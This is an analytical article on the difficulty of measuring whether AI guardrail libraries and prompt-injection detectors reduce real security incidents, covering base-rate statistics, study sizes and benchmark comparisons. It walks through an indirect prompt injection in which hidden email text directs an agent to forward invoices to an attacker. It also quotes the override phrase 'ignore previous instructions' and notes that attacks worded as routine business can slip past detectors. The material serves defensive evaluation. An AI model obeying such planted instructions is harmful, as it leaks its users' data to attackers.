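# Why it is hard to show that AI security tools reduce incidents

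## What guardrail tools do and what counts as a reduction in incidents

A guardrail library is software that a company places around a large language model, an AI system that produces text in reply to text. The library checks the model's input, its output and any action the model is about to take, and blocks or changes anything it classifies as unsafe. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such tools, describes guardrails as external mechanisms that leave the model's weights (the numbers set during training) unchanged. Companies install guardrails to keep attackers from steering the model, to hold users to their rules and to prevent leaks of confidential data. Whether organisations have fewer incidents with guardrails than they would without them is a separate question that is hard to answer.

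### One request through an email agent

The checks are easiest to follow in an agent, a program that uses a language model to take actions towards a goal. Suppose an employee asks an email agent to summarise the morning's messages. One message is from an attacker and contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to search the mailbox for invoices and forward them to a given address.

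First, the input check scans the employee's request with a detector, a classifier that labels text as an attack or as benign, and lets it through to the model. The model then proposes a tool call, which is a request to run a function outside the model. Here, the function opens the inbox. Another check compares the call with what the employee asked for. Summarising the inbox requires reading it, so the call runs. The tool output contains the messages, including the attacker's line.

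The guardrail can first stop the attack here, if a detector flags the message and the library drops it before the model reads it. Otherwise, the model reads the hidden line along with the employee's request and may propose a new tool call that forwards the invoices. The check on tool calls can still catch this, since the employee didn't ask to forward anything. Finally, an output check scans the finished summary, perhaps for personal data, before the employee sees it.

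The attacker's line is a prompt injection: text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines prompt injection as an attack that exploits the way applications combine untrusted input with a prompt from a more trusted party, such as the developer. This injection is indirect because it came from an email, not from the user. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to produce what its rules forbid, for instance by asking it to play a character who has no rules.

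### What current libraries check

Libraries differ in which of these points they cover. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails has a type of "rail" for each stage. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists rails for input, retrieved documents, the course of the conversation, tool calls and output, with input and output rails the most common. A company that sets up only those two does not check the tool call that forwards the invoices.

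OpenAI's library checks tool calls for prompt injection. A language model compares each proposed call, and then the data it returns, with the user's goal. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* gives an example in which a user asks about the weather in Tokyo and the agent tries to call both a weather function and a function that wires money. The check flags the transfer. Checks for jailbreaks and personal data run on the input and output instead. By default, the agent continues after a blocked tool call and explains the problem to the user, but a developer can make it halt.

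*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) presents a library from Meta that combines three scanners. PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier that checks user prompts and tool outputs for wording typical of jailbreaks, such as "ignore previous instructions". AlignmentCheck, which is still experimental, uses a larger language model to read the agent's reasoning and actions and flag any drift from the user's goal. CodeShield scans model-written code for insecure patterns.

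PromptGuard 2 deliberately targets a narrower range of attacks than its predecessor. The earlier version also tried to detect attempts to hijack the agent's goal in general, but Chennabasappa and colleagues found that this produced too many false alarms when the classifier had no information about the user's intent. Such false alarms seem hard to avoid, because the same sentence, such as "Please forward the invoices to this address", is an attack in a stranger's email and an ordinary request in a colleague's.

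### How developers score a detector

A detector usually returns a score, and the company chooses the threshold above which a text counts as an attack. The true-positive rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags, so a detector that flags 90 of 100 injected emails has a rate of 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags, so flagging 20 of 1,000 ordinary emails gives a rate of 2%. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both rates.

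Neither rate depends on the base rate of attacks, which is how common they are. If one email in 10,000 carries an injection, the base rate is 0.01%. Likewise, if 3 companies in 1,000 have an incident in a given year, the base rate of incidents for that year is 0.3%.

OpenAI benchmarked its prompt-injection check on 1,000 synthetic agent conversations, half of which contained an action the check should flag. With the default model, the check caught 98.6% of those actions at a false-positive rate of 1%. A base rate of 50% is convenient for testing but presumably far higher than the rate in a company's mailbox.

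Real mail will also differ in content from synthetic conversations. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs developers used to train or test a detector and the inputs it receives in use. One example is a detector trained on English chat prompts that has to classify German invoices.

### From attempt to harm

An attack that somebody makes is an attempt. It is a successful attack if it changes what the system does, and an incident if it causes harm or unauthorised access in the real world. For the hidden line in the email to get that far, several things have to go wrong in sequence:

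1. An attacker sends it.
2. The detector misses it.
3. The model complies.
4. The agent has the access that the attack needs.
5. Damage follows.

Detectors do miss attacks, and at least one vendor admits it. Constantin (2026), in *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*, quotes Mick McNeil, chief executive of the agent company Deliverance AI, as saying, "No vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection." When a detector misses the injected line, the model may still ignore it. If the model complies, the outcome depends on what the agent can reach. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* takes its title from the developer Simon Willison's phrase for agents that can read private data, process untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. An email agent that can read but not send cannot forward the invoices. Even if the agent can send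 email, the attack can fail, for example because the company's mail server refuses the message.

The usual measures cover only the detector's decision or the model's response. Wang and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful only if the guardrail allows the exchange and the model produces harmful content. They define the pass-guardrail rate as the share of attempts that the guardrail lets through, and the attack success rate as the share that get through and also draw a harmful response. Neither rate measures whether an attacker gained access or caused damage.

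Part of the reason is practical. According to the Mozilla.ai blog post *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, tests of guardrails need labelled conversations, whereas researchers who test how an agent uses its tools normally run it in an environment and look at what it did. A set of labelled texts can show whether a detector applied the right label, but not whether it prevented damage, because the set contains no working mailbox or invoices that an attack could affect.

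Vendors' tests follow the same pattern. NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* uses 215 in-house interactions with an example company chatbot, and a language model judges whether each response was the expected one. The share of policy violations detected rose from 75% with no guardrails to 98.9% with checks for unsafe content, jailbreaks and off-topic requests. The 75% presumably comes from the chatbot's own refusals, since it had only its system instructions to follow. The result is useful to someone configuring that chatbot, but it contains no information about incidents.

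Meta's test goes somewhat further along the chain, by estimating how many attacks succeed. Chennabasappa and colleagues recorded ten language models working through AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks with injections planted in tool outputs, and ran their scanners over the recordings afterwards. Without a guardrail, 17.6% of attacks succeeded. PromptGuard 2 reduced that to 7.5%. Adding AlignmentCheck reduced it to 1.75%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 47.7% to 42.7%. An attack counted as stopped if a scanner flagged the recording at any point, so even a flag raised after the harmful tool call would count. The benchmark's designers also chose what the simulated agent could access, which in a company depends on the permissions the company has granted.

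A detector that catches 90% of attacks would prevent 90% of incidents if the attacks it misses are as likely to cause damage as the ones it catches. In an invented example, attackers send a company 1,000 injected emails in a year. With no guardrail, the model complies with 100 of them, the agent has the necessary access in 50 of those cases, and damage follows in 20. A detector with a true-positive rate of 90% lets 100 of the 1,000 emails through. If those 100 are a fair sample of the whole, the model complies with 10, the agent has the access in 5 cases, and damage follows in 2, so the detector has prevented 18 of the 20 incidents.

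But if the 100 emails the detector misses are the same 100 that the model complies with, all 20 incidents still happen, and the true-positive rate is still 90%. This case is extreme, but NIST warns that detection systems can themselves be attacked and that their failures may be correlated with those of the models they monitor. An injection worded to sound like routine office business may get past both.

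### The quantity a buyer wants

What a buyer wants to know is the number of incidents the organisation would have had without the tool, minus the number it has with it, over the same period:

incidents prevented = incidents without the tool − incidents with the tool

If a company would have had five incidents in a year without a guardrail and has two with it, the guardrail has prevented three. The count should include every route an attacker could use to do the same harm. If attackers switch from planting instructions in emails to planting them in shared documents, email injections will fall, but the company may be no safer.

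The company can observe only one of the two numbers. If it ran the guardrail all year, it can count the incidents it noticed, but not the incidents it would have had without the guardrail. If it counts zero, the tool may have prevented four incidents or there may have been none to prevent, and the company's records would look the same either way. Logs of blocked inputs don't resolve this, because a blocked input might not have led to an incident if it had been let through.

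Any estimate therefore needs a substitute for the missing number. One option is the company's incident count from the previous year, but since then attackers may have changed their methods and the company may have switched to a model that is harder to fool. Another is the count from a similar company without the tool, but that comparison is open to confounding, a difference between users and non-users that itself affects how many incidents they have. For example, companies that buy guardrails may also have larger security teams, so they might have fewer incidents even if the guardrail did nothing. Confounding can also make a guardrail look less effective than it is, if companies buy guardrails because attackers already target them more than others.

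Random assignment would deal with this. If a coin toss decided which of many companies got the tool, the two groups would be alike on average in everything else. The difference in their average incident counts would then estimate the tool's average effect, though not its effect on any single company. Nobody appears to have published even a non-random comparison of incident rates for AI security tools.

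The phrase "with the tool" is also vague. According to NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails*, the library passes requests on to the model if no rails are configured, so a company can install it and get no protection from it. Protection also depends on which model runs a check. In OpenAI's benchmark, the prompt-injection check caught 98.6% of unsafe actions with the default model and none with GPT-4.1 nano, both at a 1% false-positive rate. Two companies that report using the same product may therefore have quite different defences, and an average over both would describe neither very well.

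Three problems make it hard to estimate how much a guardrail reduces incidents. The first is causal attribution, which means showing that the tool, and not something else, changed the number of incidents. The second is low base rates, because most organisations will have few incidents to count in any year, with or without a guardrail. The third is reporting gaps, because organisations fail to notice some incidents and do not disclose others. The available evidence comes from laboratory tests, product comparisons, records from live systems, public incident records and, in conventional cybersecurity, comparisons between organisations. Each kind of evidence has at least one of these problems.

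## The statistics of rare incidents

Because attacks are rare among the documents that a detector reads, most of its alerts can be false even when its error rates are low. Incidents are also rare, so a study has to follow a very large number of organisations to distinguish a guardrail's effect from chance.

### Why most alerts can be false

Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are attacks. Suppose a share b of all documents contains an attack. A detector with a true-positive rate TPR and a false-positive rate FPR correctly flags b × TPR of all documents and wrongly flags (1 − b) × FPR of them. Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags:

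precision = (b × TPR) / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR)

This applies Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of an alert given an attack into the probability of an attack given an alert.

Suppose an agent reads a million documents, and 1 in 100,000 contains an injection. Its detector has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, so it flags 8 of the 10 attacks and about 10,000 of the 999,990 benign documents. Its precision is 8 in 10,008, or 0.08%, and a reviewer would open about 1,250 alerts for each attack found.

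Raising the true-positive rate barely helps, because precision would still be only 0.1% if the detector caught all ten attacks. For half of its alerts to be correct, the detector could raise only 8 false alerts in a million documents, a false-positive rate of about 0.0008%.

Tests that contain many attacks hide this problem. In OpenAI's benchmark, where half the conversations contained an unsafe action, about 99% of the check's alerts were correct. If the true-positive and false-positive rates stayed the same but only one input in 100,000 were an attack, about 0.1% of alerts would be correct. Overall accuracy is even more misleading. The detector in the example labels 99% of documents correctly, but a detector that never flagged anything would label 99.999% correctly.

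*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied this argument to software that searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. Axelsson imagined a site with a couple of dozen users, a million log records a day and two intrusions a day, each of which leaves traces in ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion and had a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms would be real. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be. Axelsson expected the site's security officer to learn quickly to ignore all alarms. Axelsson acknowledged that the base rate was an assumption, but any similarly low rate leads to much the same result.

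Unlike the system in Axelsson's case, a guardrail that blocks automatically works even if nobody believes its alerts. In the example above, it would stop 8 of the 10 attacks despite a precision of 0.08%, so low precision doesn't show that a guardrail fails to prevent incidents. But it would also keep 10,000 harmless documents from the agent, and a report of "10,008 attacks blocked" would overstate the true number more than a thousandfold. A company that can't tolerate losing so many documents will raise the threshold or switch the guardrail off, and either change lets more attacks through.

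*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as an alternative to acting on every alarm or ignoring them all. Waiting for further alarms could help because, in the example, each alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 80, the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate. One alarm raises the odds from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,250, but three independent alarms raise them to about 5 to 1 in favor of an attack. Waiting suits attacks that leave traces over several days, but an email containing a prompt injection may do its damage the first time the agent reads it. Running the same detector on that email three times would add nothing, because it would normally make the same mistake each time.

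### False alarms over a whole task

An agent may read many tool outputs during one task. If the guardrail stops the task whenever the detector flags an output, a benign task finishes only if every output passes. If false alarms are independent and the false-positive rate is 1% per output, a benign task with 20 outputs has a 0.99^20, or about 82%, chance of finishing, so the guardrail stops about 18% of such tasks. Stopping only 1% of them would require a false-positive rate of about 0.05% per output.

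In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) measured how false alarms on individual outputs add up over a task by replaying the correct tool calls for AgentDojo's 97 tasks with no attacks present. This produced 339 harmless outputs, an average of 3.5 per task. ProtectAI's first detector flagged 3.5% of the outputs, which would have stopped 12.4% of the tasks. PIGuard, another open detector, flagged 29.5% of the outputs, including a confirmation that the user's password had changed, and would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks. If errors were independent, the detectors would be expected to stop about 12% and 70% of the tasks. That estimate is close for the first detector but too high for PIGuard, presumably because PIGuard's false alarms were concentrated in some tasks.

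The best detectors did far better. The larger version of Meta's PromptGuard 2 flagged 0.6% of outputs and would have stopped 2.1% of tasks. But these tasks are short, and the same rate would stop about 11% of tasks with 20 outputs.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but it can also make a detector miss many more attacks. At its default threshold, PIGuard caught almost three quarters of AgentDojo's injections. When Liu raised the threshold until PIGuard flagged only 1% of benign outputs, it caught 2.1% of the injections. Even that 1% false alarm rate is more than a thousand times the rate needed for half the alerts in the earlier example to be correct.

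### How many organisations a comparison needs

Precision concerns the detector. To learn whether guardrails reduce incidents, researchers would have to compare organisations, and here the low base rate of incidents determines how many they need. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of organisations in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

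Here p₁ is the share of organisations that have an incident in a year without the tool, and p₂ is the share with it. The value 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, so if the tool did nothing, the study would still find a difference 5% of the time. The value 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, so if the tool has the assumed effect, the study will detect it 80% of the time. The term in square brackets measures how much the counts vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference between p₁ and p₂, detecting a small effect requires a very large study.

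| Yearly incident rate without and with the tool | Share of incidents prevented | Organisations per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2% and 0.2% | 90% | about 520 |
| 2% and 1% | 50% | about 2,300 |
| 2% and 1.6% | 20% | about 17,300 |
| 0.12% and 0.06% | 50% | about 39,000 |

The rate of 0.12% in the last row is one insurer's claims rate. The two studies of a 50% reduction differ greatly in size, but each would be expected to record about 70 incidents, roughly 47 without the tool and 23 with it. Statistical power depends on the number of incidents, so a lower base rate requires more organisations. A single company, or a vendor with a few dozen customers, has no prospect of recording that many incidents in a year.

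The same arithmetic applies to individual users. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Herley (2016) estimates that if an attack has one victim per million users each year, a study of any countermeasure would probably have to observe millions of users for several years. That seems about right, since by the formula, detecting a halving of this rate takes about 47 million user-years in each group.

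The choice of outcome also affects how large the study must be, because counting incidents from every route dilutes the effect. Suppose attacks on AI systems cause a quarter of all security incidents and a guardrail prevents half of those. The overall rate then falls from 2% to 1.75%, and the study needs about 46,000 organisations per group. If researchers count only incidents that began with an attack on an AI system, the relative effect is larger, but they may miss incidents caused by attackers who switched to other routes.

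A longer study can include fewer companies. If researchers followed each company for five years, and the yearly incident rate was 2% in one group and 1% in the other, about 470 companies per group would be enough. But few companies will keep the same model and guardrail for five years, so the result would apply to a mixture of products, most of them out of date.

All these numbers are probably too low, because the formula treats organisations as independent. Many companies use the same few models, and one new attack could hit dozens of them in the same week. Fifty incidents from one campaign carry much less information than fifty unrelated ones. Random assignment would not remove this problem, and without random assignment researchers would also have to deal with confounding.

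### What a clean record shows

If a vendor points out that none of its customers has had an incident, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the true incident rate. When no incident occurs in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n. This is because, at a rate of p, the probability of n trials without an incident is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

So if 100 companies use a guardrail for a year without an incident, the true rate could be as high as 3% a year. That is above the 2% used in the earlier example for companies with no guardrail. If 100 unprotected companies each had a 2% risk, there would be a 13% chance that none of them had an incident. If their risk were 0.12%, the chance would be 89%, and a clean record would be almost no evidence about the tool's effect. To show that the true rate is below 0.12%, the vendor would need about 2,500 organisation-years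 without an incident.

The rule applies to tests of detectors too. The smaller version of PromptGuard 2 raised no false alarms on Liu's 339 AgentDojo outputs, and none on another 1,533 from a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Zero in 1,872 is still consistent with a false-positive rate as high as 0.16%, about 200 times the 0.0008% needed for even odds in the earlier example. A tester would need about 375,000 benign inputs without a false alarm to demonstrate a rate that low.

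### Why average losses are harder to compare

Companies care more about the damage from incidents than about their number, but average losses are harder to compare reliably than incident counts, because a few very large losses can dominate the average.

Suppose 19 out of 20 incidents cost $50,000 each and the twentieth costs $20 million. In a group of 1,000 companies without a guardrail, 20 have an incident, and by luck all 20 are small. The total loss is $1 million, or $1,000 per company. In a group of 1,000 with a guardrail, only 10 have an incident, but one of them is large. The total is about $20.5 million, or $20,450 per company. The guardrail halved the number of incidents, but the average loss is about 20 times as high in the group that uses it.

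A study would have to be very large to average this out. With these costs and a fall in the incident rate from 2% to 1%, comparing average losses takes about 43,000 companies per group, while comparing incident rates takes 2,300. Comparing losses takes more companies because the study has to include enough $20 million incidents, and only 1 company in 1,000 has one in a year without the tool. Leaving out the largest losses would make the average more stable, but the company may have bought the guardrail to prevent those losses.

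### How better detection can hide a benefit

The calculations so far assume that researchers can count every incident. In practice, they can count only recorded incidents. The recorded count is the true number multiplied by the reporting rate.

A guardrail can change both the number of incidents and the reporting rate. Because it logs inputs and tool calls, a company may be able to trace a payment that would previously have gone unexplained to an injected email. If the guardrail reduces true incidents from 10 to 5 while the reporting rate rises from 20% to 60%, recorded incidents rise from 2 to 3. Anyone who looks only at the records will conclude that things have got worse, although the number of incidents has halved. Recorded incidents would fall only if the reporting rate stayed below 40%.

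Incident records can also overstate a tool's benefit. Suppose that 4 of a company's 10 incidents are obvious and the other 6 go unnoticed. If the guardrail stops only the crude attacks that caused the 4 obvious incidents, recorded incidents fall from 4 to 0 while true incidents fall from 10 to 6. The records then show a 100% reduction, although the guardrail prevented only 40% of incidents.

A low reporting rate means that studies need more organisations, even if the tool doesn't affect that rate. If both groups record only 20% of their incidents, a study looking for a fall from 2% to 1% has to detect a fall from 0.4% to 0.2%, which takes about 11,700 organisations per group. A clean record also becomes weaker evidence, since 100 organisation-years with no recorded incident would be consistent with a true rate as high as about 15%. More data can solve these problems, but if the reporting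 rate differs between the groups, a larger study would only make researchers more confident in the wrong answer. They would need to look for incidents in the same way in both groups, using a method that doesn't rely on the guardrail's own logs.

### Claims that no observation could refute

Herley argues that even unlimited data could not refute a claim of the form "you are insecure without this measure". Someone would have to find a system that is secure without the measure, but a secure system is one that will avoid bad outcomes indefinitely, and nobody can observe that. If a company runs an agent without a guardrail for five years and nothing happens, a vendor can reply that the attack hasn't come yet. Herley used a six-character lower-case password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that does not refute the claim that such a password is insecure either.

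The claim that a measure is sufficient for security is much easier to refute than the claim that it is necessary, because one successful attack is enough. A new attack can justify adding a measure, but no observation can show that an existing one is unnecessary, so measures tend to accumulate. *Uncertainty in security* (2025) builds on this argument and describes a selection pressure on security systems to add controls, along with friction when anyone tries to remove them. A security manager who wanted to drop a guardrail would face this friction because nobody could prove that the company would be just as safe without it.

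Saying instead that a measure "improves security" doesn't help much. Herley points out several ways to explain away a study that finds no difference between users and non-users. The measure may be a backup that matters only when the main defence fails, just as lifeboats make no difference to passengers unless the ship sinks. Attackers may have ignored the route that the measure closes because another was easier. Or the attack may be so rare that the study had too little statistical power to detect a difference.

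Herley makes an exception for claims about incident rates. If someone claims that a measure improves observed outcomes under stated conditions, a study that finds no improvement contradicts the claim. For example, someone might claim that companies with a certain guardrail have half as many incidents a year as similar companies without it. If researchers randomly assigned 2,300 companies to each group and found 46 incidents in each, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −0.8 to +0.8 percentage points. Halving a rate of 2% would make a difference of 1 point, so the result would count strongly against the claim.

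The same result would not rule out that the guardrail prevents a fifth of incidents, a difference of only 0.4 points. A finding of no difference could never rule out that it prevents at least a few. The claim therefore becomes testable only when the vendor states how large a reduction it claims, and the objection about low power then becomes a question of what a large enough study would cost. The vendor also has to state the conditions under which the claim applies. Herley's example of a useless condition is "given a sufficiently motivated attacker", since a defender of the measure can always say that the attackers weren't motivated enough. A usable condition for a guardrail might be that the agent reads email from outside the company, can send messages, and has the tool-call check switched on.

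Schneier (2016), in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, replied that the argument is "both true and not true". He agreed about the ratchet, but thought people can still estimate and compare the cost-effectiveness of measures, even if this is often more of an art than a science. In the comments below the post, Herley agreed that such comparisons are possible and called for more of them, but added that it is hard to know when a failure to see any benefit should count as evidence of waste. Another commenter, Adam Shostack, contrasted the claim that no programming language is secure, which is unfalsifiable, with the falsifiable claim that one way of writing database queries is less prone to injection attacks than another.

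Researchers have tested claims of this kind in conventional security. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) collected 18 studies that relate security measures to outcomes in real organisations. This supports Schneier's view that comparison is possible and suggests that the lack of similar studies for guardrails is a practical problem rather than a logical one.

A more fundamental objection is that falsification is the wrong standard. Spring, Moore and Pym (2017) raised this objection in *Practicing a Science of Security*, responding to a later survey by Herley and van Oorschot, *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*. Spring, Moore and Pym argue that biologists and sociologists mostly explain mechanisms, and don't usually state laws that a single counterexample would refute. They think randomised trials, case studies, natural experiments and models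 are all useful, and that researchers can't design a good trial without some knowledge of the mechanism. This seems right for guardrails. Someone who knows how an injected email leads to a forwarded invoice knows which incidents to count and which companies are at risk. But a buyer who wants to know how many incidents a guardrail prevents still needs a comparison, because knowing the mechanism isn't enough to work out that number.

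Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Security*, also doubts that anyone can establish once and for all that a defence works. Böhme argues that a good benchmark result can't show that a security mechanism is effective in general, so researchers should look for an attack that gets through, repair both the system and the defence, and start again. This is a sensible way to improve a guardrail, but it makes the guardrail harder to evaluate because each repair changes the product. A study that takes a year to collect its 70 incidents may measure a version that the vendor has already replaced.

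## Laboratory tests of attack detectors

A laboratory test is much quicker than a study of real incidents. A researcher runs a detector over texts that are already labeled, counts the mistakes, and can repeat the test when the next version comes out. However, the detector's score depends heavily on which texts the researcher chose.

### How a benchmark scores a detector

To build a benchmark, researchers collect and label attacks and benign texts. For indirect injection, they usually take attacks from templates or public collections and insert them into emails, tables or tool outputs. They then run the detector on every text and compare its scores with the labels.

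The simplest summary of a detector's test results is accuracy, the share of texts it labels correctly. Suppose a benchmark contains 500 injected emails and 500 benign ones. Detector A flags 495 of the injected emails and 100 of the benign ones, for an accuracy of 89.5%. Detector B flags 350 injected emails and 5 benign ones, for 84.5%. Despite its higher accuracy, A would block a fifth of a company's harmless mail, and the company would probably switch it off. Because the benchmark has equal numbers of injected and benign emails, accuracy gives equal weight to the rates of false alarms and missed attacks, but a real mailbox may contain thousands of benign emails for every attack.

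Many papers report F1 instead, which combines precision with the true-positive rate (TPR):

F1 = 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR)

F1 has the same weakness, because precision depends on the base rate. A detector with a true-positive rate of 98% and a false-positive rate of 1% has an F1 of 0.98 on a balanced set. If only one text in 100,000 is an attack, the same detector has an F1 of about 0.002.

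The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign text, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It does not depend on the base rate, but it averages over all possible thresholds, including many that no company would use. On AgentDojo, Liu measured an AUC of 0.83 for PIGuard and 0.90 for a general-purpose language model instructed to look for injections. At a false-positive rate of 1%, however, PIGuard caught 2.1% of the injections and the language model caught 57.4%.

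The share of attacks a detector catches at a 1% false-positive rate is therefore more informative than its accuracy, F1 or AUC. A 1% rate is still too high when attacks are rare, but it is much closer to a usable setting than PIGuard's default threshold, which flagged 20% of benign outputs in the same test.

This measure needs many benign texts. Liu's main AgentDojo test had 585, so about six of them determined the threshold. For another language model in the test, a few benign texts with unusually high scores made the result very uncertain. The estimated detection rate was 55.3%, with a 95% interval from 26.6% to 75.2%.

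### Fifteen detectors on three benchmarks

Liu's October 2026 preprint covers fifteen detectors that anyone can download, some after accepting a licence. Liu planted an attack everywhere that AgentDojo allows one, replayed the correct tool calls, and counted an output as injected if it differed from its counterpart in the earlier attack-free replay.

Liu first tried a seemingly simpler method, searching each output for the text of the attack. But AgentDojo splits long passages across lines, so the search missed every copy of one multi-line attack and labelled those outputs benign. A detector that correctly flagged them would have appeared to raise false alarms.

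The second agent benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. It contains no attacks, so Liu added some to product names, which a seller on a marketplace could write. The third benchmark, BIPIA, inserts instructions into emails, tables and answers to programming questions. Results for seven of the fifteen detectors show how much the choice of benchmark matters:

| Detector | BIPIA attacks caught | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | Benign AgentDojo tasks blocked | Benign τ-bench tasks blocked |
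|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 59.8% | 20.9% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 28.9% | 6.7% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 17.5% | 67.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 69.1% | 80.3% |
| PromptGuard 2 (larger) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% |

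The detection figures use a threshold that gives a 1% false-positive rate on each benchmark, while the blocked-task figures use each detector's default threshold. A company therefore can't assume that a single threshold would give it both figures in a table row. JasperLS, the worst detector for false alarms, would have blocked 97.9% of the benign tasks in AgentDojo and 99.6% of those in τ-bench.

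PIGuard caught the most attacks on BIPIA but ranked thirteenth of fifteen detectors on AgentDojo. Mozilla.ai compared open guardrails using BIPIA and concluded that PIGuard was effective against indirect injection. A company that relied on that conclusion to protect an agent like AgentDojo's would have chosen one of the worst detectors tested.

Liu compared whole rankings using Kendall's τ, which is based on how many pairs of detectors two benchmarks rank in the same order. It is 1 if they agree on every pair, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and 0 if they agree on half, as would be expected by chance. For detection, the correlation was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo. It was 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench, which means that they agreed on about 64% of pairs.

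Detectors that flagged many harmless outputs on one agent benchmark usually did so on the other. The correlation for false positives was 0.67, which means the two benchmarks ranked about 84% of detector pairs in the same order. With only fifteen detectors, these correlations are imprecise, and the 0.28 could easily be a chance result or an underestimate. The reversals in the table are harder to attribute to chance, such as Prismor's fall from 72.2% to 15.2% while Sheltron rose from 20.1% to 95.2%.

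False alarm rates on ordinary text poorly predicted false alarm rates on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of business emails and 0.5% of web pages, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs and 66.9% of those from τ-bench. Before buying, a company can measure the detector's false alarm rate without any attacks by running it on tool outputs from its own agent.

### What the detectors had learned

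Liu also looked for the benchmarks' texts in the detectors' training data, but only two developers had published enough data to check. PIGuard's training set contained 1,116 BIPIA inputs, including complete emails and tables with attacks in them. It included 65 of the 75 text attacks that BIPIA sets aside for training. It included none of the attacks reserved for testing, which are the ones behind the 95.1% figure. The test still measures performance on familiar material, because the same researchers wrote both sets of attacks and inserted them into the same kinds of document.

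Training on an attack's wording was not enough by itself for a detector to catch the attack reliably in a tool's output. PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing those 53 attacks and 55.8% of the outputs containing the other nine. Liu found no attack text shared between Horizon-Labs's training data and any of the benchmarks, but its developers had trained it on documents and tool responses with planted instructions, and it did best on both agent benchmarks.

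Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training inputs. The InjecAgent comparison is good evidence for this because the attacks differ only in whether they were in the training data, but it includes only nine unseen attacks. The rest of the evidence comes mostly from two detectors. The search for benchmark attacks in the training data also looked only for exact copies, so it could have missed paraphrases.

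Small formatting changes also affected the results. AgentDojo returns records that label each value with a field name. When Liu removed the field names, PIGuard's false-positive rate at the default threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it caught about as many attacks as before. Sheltron accepts a tag that identifies the source of a text. Its false-positive rate on τ-bench fell from 85.6% to 4.4% when the text had the tag for a tool result instead of a generic one. But neither kind of change made a weak detector strong. Without field names, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo's attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

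### Leaving out a whole dataset

Liu tested detectors that other people had trained. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained new classifiers to measure how much the usual way of testing overstates their performance. The classifiers were linear probes, simple models that use a language model's internal activations to estimate the probability that a text is an attack. Fomin combined 18 public datasets totaling about 105,000 texts.

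The usual method is cross-validation. The researcher mixes the datasets, divides the mixture into five parts, trains the detector on four and tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. Every test text then comes from a dataset that also supplied training texts. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the researcher instead trains the detector on all the datasets but one and tests it on that one.

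For probes on Llama 3.1 8B, AUC was 0.996 under cross-validation but 0.912 when Fomin left whole datasets out of the training data. The chance that a benign text scores higher than an attack therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four language models, leaving out whole datasets lowered the pooled AUC by 8.0 to 16.5 points. The effect varied widely by dataset. On a collection of benign Enron business emails, the probe raised false alarms on 0.8% of messages when the training data included other Enron emails and on 17.4% when it included none. On another dataset, safeguard, accuracy fell by only 1.2 points.

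The gap may exist because the probes learned to recognise datasets. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only benign texts, so a classifier can use the typical layout of an Enron email to label it benign without learning anything about attacks. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify the source of a text, and it was right up to 96.6% of the time. But when Fomin removed 14 internal features that looked like such shortcuts, AUC changed by only 0.1 points, so Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard remedies did not close the gap either.

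Fomin works for Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, and presented the paper at a workshop of the ICLR machine-learning conference. This commercial interest is less of a concern for the drop in AUC, which counts against Fomin's own classifiers, than for the paper's comparison with Meta's guardrails, in which the probes do better on indirect attacks. Testing on a left-out dataset gives only a rough idea of how a detector would perform at a particular company. If the datasets resemble one another more than they resemble the company's traffic, the real drop will be larger.

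### Prompts that nobody had published

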